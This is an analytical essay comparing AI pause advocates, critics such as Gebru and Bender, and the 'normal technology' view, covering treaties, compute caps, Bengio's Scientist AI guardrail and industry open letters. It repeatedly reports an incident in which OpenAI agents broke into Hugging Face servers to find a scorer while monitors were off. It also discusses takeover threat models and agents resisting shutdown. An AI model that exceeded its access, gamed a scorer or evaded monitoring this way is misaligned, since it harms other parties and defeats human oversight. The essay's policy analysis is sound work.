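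Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, but people now buy drinks containing sweeteners that provide almost none. A superintelligence might similarly want something that correlated with high scores in training but has little to do with people's welfare. It would then have a reason to take the resources people depend on and stop them from switching it off. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

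AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

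The review is a good argument against the certainty in the book's title, but a weaker one against the call for a ban. Suppose someone thinks each of three things has an even chance of being true: developers get the goals wrong, such a system would then defeat humanity, and nothing happens beforehand to make people change course. If each estimate already takes the others into account, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. No government would license a power station with that chance of killing everybody. The risk would be small enough to ignore only if at least one of the three figures were tiny.

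The agents' break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the claim about goals, since OpenAI had set them tasks and they went looking for a scorer on another company's servers. It is much weaker evidence that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it, because OpenAI did contain the agents, although rather late.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they want to outlaw publishing research into more powerful methods. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, draws on MIRI's research to propose an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. He acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless work. A data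 centre training a weather model may look much like one training a language model.

Yudkowsky has also said that states should be willing to bomb data centres that break the rules. Someone who worries mainly about concentrated power may distrust a worldwide inspectorate backed by air strikes.

### Tools instead of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would prohibit less. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and objects to combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. According to its website, developers must not build systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once until they can guarantee that these systems are secure. He uses the term Tool AI for systems that lack at least one of the three. The program AlphaGo, for example, beat the world's best Go players but does nothing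 else.

To enforce this, Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. A computer running at the second limit would take about 116 days to reach the first. Inspectors can count operations more easily than they can measure intelligence. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits. He also wants developers of systems that combine all three properties to be liable for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers were careful, with lighter rules for everyone else. Companies would then have a financial reason to leave out one of the properties.

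Aguirre's criteria for what to prohibit differ from those of Mitchell and colleagues. They would prohibit a warehouse program that writes its own code without limits, whereas Aguirre might allow it because it only runs a warehouse. Aguirre would count a very capable system that answers questions on every subject but never acts as a tool, and the paper on autonomous agents gives no reason to oppose it, but Gebru would still object that nobody can test it for every use.

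Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors work out the idea of a system that never acts in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has one part that proposes theories to explain the data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. It is supposed to keep several theories in mind at once, with a probability for each. They want scientists to use it for research, and developers to use it as a guardrail on other companies' agents or their own. In simplified form, the guardrail would estimate the chance that a proposed action a does harm, given the data D, as

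P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T),

where the sum runs over the theories T.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. The most likely theory, with a probability of 0.8, is that the folder contains only duplicates and deleting it is harmless. Another theory, with a probability of 0.2, is that it contains a hospital's only copy of its records, in which case the chance of harm is 0.95. The overall chance of harm is 0.19, so a guardrail with a risk limit of one in a thousand would block the deletion, while a system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

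The proposal depends on the guardrail predicting an action's effects roughly as well as the agent can cause them. People could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out the answers. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. If the designers counted only deaths and injuries, an arrest based on a false match would not qualify as harm.

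Even so, Bengio's alternative addresses an old complaint in "Stochastic Parrots", since he doesn't want AI that imitates people or tries to please them. Bender and her co-authors objected to imitation because readers trust it too easily, while Bengio objects partly because a system that copies people might also copy their wish to survive.

### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve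 Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. This one sets two conditions instead of a time limit, which is an improvement because time alone doesn't make anything safer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said that it simply required adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description fits the first condition, on safety, since regulators also demand evidence that a drug is safe. It fits the second, on public support, less well, because a drug company doesn't have to persuade the public to want its drug.

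Neither condition specifies who decides whether it has been met. A "broad consensus" could mean 70 per cent of experts or 95, and the result would be different if linguists and sociologists counted as experts on AI along with the people who build it.

The institute released a poll with the statement. According to Fortune (2025), 64 per cent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95 per cent includes people who weren't sure.

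### The companies offer to slow down

In July 2026, people who build AI systems published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. All 1,134 people who signed on the first day worked at companies that build leading AI models, and they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). It was for the companies' own staff, so the critics' absence doesn't show whether they agreed with it.

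In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing everyone down at once, according to the text in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They say that AI that automates AI research could run ahead of anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The request is more limited than the letter's title suggests, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

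Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Whether the comparison is right depends on how much each company expects to lose from the added risk of disaster. Suppose a company would gain $100 billion by racing while its rivals slowed down, and a disaster would cost it $500 billion. If racing raises the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points, the added risk costs the company $150 billion on average, which is more than it gains, so it would slow down once it could check that its rivals had. If racing adds only 10 points, the average cost is $50 billion, and the company would break an agreement to slow down even if it knew its rivals were keeping it.

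Tools for checking would be enough in the first case. The second would also require someone to punish cheats, and the letter doesn't specify who. The example also suggests how people can sincerely fear extinction and keep building. The company would lose only the $500 billion, and most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in it.

According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Such a voluntary pause can prevent an accident, but the company chooses when it starts, what it covers and when it ends.

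In September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) by the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to go further and coordinate. It called joint efforts to slow down "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe, although lawmakers could also pass a law. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may need a law to protect them from competition lawsuits.

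Amodei then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*, he cited the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of the "catastrophic damage" that more capable systems might do. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed, and said OpenAI intended to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google also backed Amodei. President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

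Evaluators with that access might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors weren't running during the test that led to the break-in. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, which it couldn't do to an inspector with a legal right to be there. In its editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), Business Standard suspected "performative virtue signalling". It noted that AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds that year and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. It also reported that Altman might postpone OpenAI's share sale because of safety concerns. If he does, that will be better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because the company will have given something up.

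### What the critics replied

That autumn, Timnit Gebru responded that AI companies were making "a ploy for regulatory capture" when they should face liability under existing laws (Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In September, she had also argued that talk of extinction can obscure who is accountable (NeoTeo (2026), *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms*). In his introduction to a November interview with Gebru about AI, the journalist Gil Duran asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and power (Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

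Some warnings of extinction are hard to describe as marketing because they reflect badly on the speaker's own company. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both work on safety at Anthropic, publicly supported a colleague who had resigned over the danger, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

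But the charge of capture can hold even if nobody is lying, because a company can honestly think its technology is dangerous and still prefer rules that only a very rich company can follow. A better test of the charge is to ask who wrote a proposed rule, who checks compliance and who pays when something goes wrong. Amodei's evaluators do fairly badly on the first question, since the companies made the offer themselves. A court that ordered OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face under an old law would do well on all three. However, a court can act only after the harm, which would be too late for the human extinction that pause advocates worry about.

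### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both the race to build AGI and proposals to ban it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which brought major changes, but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from the much slower process of people adopting those products and changing how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

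They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change things in the world. People can restrict a system's power without limiting its capability by controlling what it can reach, watching what it does and keeping the means to stop it. They prefer this to denying most people access to advanced AI, which they think would be hard to enforce as the technology got cheaper and would leave a few organisations with too much power.

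The Hugging Face break-in is awkward for them, because slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that does harm while its developer is still testing it. But the break-in also supports part of their case, since ordinary security measures, such as closing off the software store and running the monitors, might have prevented it. The rapid recent progress in mathematics is consistent with their view, since methods can improve quickly while institutions change slowly. Faster improvement does, however, leave everyone else less time to prepare.

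The table compares the three positions. Each column simplifies the views of a group whose members disagree. An asterisk marks an answer inferred from writing on related questions.

| Issue | Critics | Pause advocates | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected capability | Many doubt that present methods lead to AGI | Superintelligence, perhaps within years | Large effects, spread over decades |
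| Main harm | Discrimination, exploited labour and concentrated power | Loss of control, ending in extinction or in people losing all say | Accidents, misuse and inequality |
| Who is responsible | Companies that build and sell AI | Developers, and governments that let them race | Organisations that use AI as well as those that build it* |
| Remedy | Disclosure, liability and no fully autonomous agents | A prohibition or treaty, with limits on computing | Security, monitoring and ordinary regulation |
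| Condition for resuming | None for AGI as a goal; agents must stay under people's control* | Scientific consensus on safety and, for many, public support | No halt, so no condition |
| Preferred alternative | Systems for a stated task, with affected people involved in the design | Tool AI or Scientist AI | General and narrow products under human control |

### Where the critics and pause advocates agree

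Both camps oppose agents without limits, but they would set different limits. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped organise, says nobody should design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. An agent that rewrites its own safeguards to avoid being switched off would break both this rule and Mitchell and colleagues' rule, but one that can write any code and always lets people switch it off might break only Mitchell and colleagues' rule.

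Both camps support limited tools, but they differ on how limited those tools should be. The institute's press release for the superintelligence statement recommends controllable tools that "solve specific problems" in fields such as health, energy and education, a recommendation DAIR could also have made. However, Aguirre counts a general chatbot as a tool if it isn't too capable or autonomous, whereas Gebru sees a chatbot meant for every purpose as a system without a defined scope.

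The two camps are closer on self-regulation. The declaration calls for independent bodies with real authority to review highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, "not industry self-regulation", and says companies must not have undue influence over the rules. Hanna and Bender had called the companies' promises to President Biden toothless. On these principles, both camps should doubt the value of evaluators whom a company can dismiss.

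The two camps sound most alike when they argue that nobody has to build AGI. Aguirre rejects the idea that it is "inevitable" and says such stories disempower people. In a roadmap published with its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute objects to the same word and says the fight over AI is "about power, not progress". Yudkowsky and Gebru both reject the reasoning behind several leading laboratories, which is that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do.

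### Three test cases

Despite these agreements, the two camps might make different decisions about a particular system. Neither camp seems to have discussed the following three cases in this form, so the answers are inferences from their published arguments.

Suppose a company builds an AGI and can prove that it will always obey its owner. This would remove most of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, which is that nobody can control such a system. Other pause advocates would still have reasons to object. The superintelligence statement requires public support as well as safety, and the declaration opposes AI monopolies. Gebru would probably object more strongly than before, since an obedient AGI would let its owner do without the employees, suppliers and officials who can now refuse. Margaret Mitchell's response is harder to predict, because her argument about agents is mostly that people must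 keep control, and here a single company would have that control.

The answers are very different for a police force whose narrow face-matching program produces many more false matches for Black people. The critics would want the program withdrawn. Neither the superintelligence statement nor Aguirre's prohibition covers it, because it isn't general or autonomous. The declaration might help by letting someone wrongly arrested sue the developer over a defect, but none of its 33 principles mentions discrimination. Most pause advocates would presumably be glad to see the program fixed or banned, but wouldn't consider that their campaign's job.

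The police program is also a problem for the view that limited tools are the answer. Because its task is narrow and stated, testers can measure its errors for each group, which makes the discrimination easier to prove but does not prevent it. Even if the developer made it equally accurate for everyone, many critics would still oppose it as a more efficient means of surveillance.

Finally, several governments might set up a joint project to build AGI, with no private owner and no profit. Yudkowsky and Soares would oppose it, since they mean "anyone" in their title literally. People who signed the superintelligence statement could accept the project once it had met both conditions. Public ownership would not answer Gebru's objection about testing, and she and her co-authors have also written about "digital border walls", which governments build. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dislike putting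 so much power in one place. A government project may therefore be the easiest of the three for the two camps to oppose together, though they would object to different things.

### Joint campaigns and refusals

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is the closest thing so far to a joint campaign. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that unions, religious groups, conservative broadcasters and progressive organisations wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its endorsers include PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, as well as Signal president Meredith Whittaker, whose warning about agents and private data is close to the critics' concerns.

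According to a page from the AI Now Institute, Whittaker mocked the 2023 statement on extinction as technology leaders overpromising their product. Three years later she endorsed a ban on superintelligence, but she had not necessarily changed her mind. Someone who thinks superintelligence is mostly a sales pitch has no reason to oppose banning it, and the declaration also covers causes she has long campaigned for, such as people's right to control their data.

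The declaration's endorsers also include Globaia, whose guide to the ideologies behind AGI is based on Gebru and Torres's work, and Effective Altruism Estonia, which belongs to one of the movements the guide criticises. Mark Gubrud, the physicist who used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" as early as 1997, is also on the list.

Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Hanna, Raji and Blili-Hamelin don't appear among the endorsers as of May 2026. This doesn't show that they oppose the declaration. The organisers may not have asked them, and some may have agreed with the text but not wanted to sign beside Bannon. The declaration contains a good deal they could support, including liability for developers, labels on synthetic media, no legal personhood for AI and no shifting of blame from a company to its software. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote "Stochastic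 Parrots", had asked for several of these in 2023. But the declaration doesn't cover the workers who label traumatic text, electricity and water use, or policing. A coalition that includes both Bannon and the American Federation of Teachers could probably agree on protecting children more easily than on racial discrimination.

The organisers' polling suggests that this broad approach is popular. In a web survey of 1,004 likely voters, 72 per cent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Support for prohibition was 64 per cent in an October 2025 poll, but the samples were different, so the increase isn't good evidence that opinion had changed. The Future of Life Institute was behind both polls. People also often agree with a principle in a survey without wanting to give anything up for it.

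A narrower campaign might be easier than one with 33 principles, and data centres are a plausible target. Gebru objects to the environmental damage they do and, according to Duran, says they aren't really necessary. Pause advocates want fewer large training runs, which some data centres are built for. Residents who stopped a new data centre could please both camps. The two could disagree if the company offered to run it entirely on spare wind power, which would answer one of Gebru's objections but none of Yudkowsky's. It would also be hard to interest pause advocates in blocking a data centre that only processed border surveillance footage.

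Legal inspection may be a better choice, because it doesn't depend on what anyone expects AI to become. Inspectors who could enter a company uninvited and publish their findings could look for both an agent escaping from a sandbox and a hiring program that rejects disabled people. The two camps would still disagree about which to look for first, and about whether inspectors should be able to order a company to stop training a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

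Politicians had begun to side with the pause advocates by late November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Bender objects to companies' unsubstantiated claims of power, and she would presumably object to Wang's figure too, since nobody has said what being 1,000 times smarter would mean. She could still support a bill to do what Ansari proposed if it also dealt with the systems Meta already sells.
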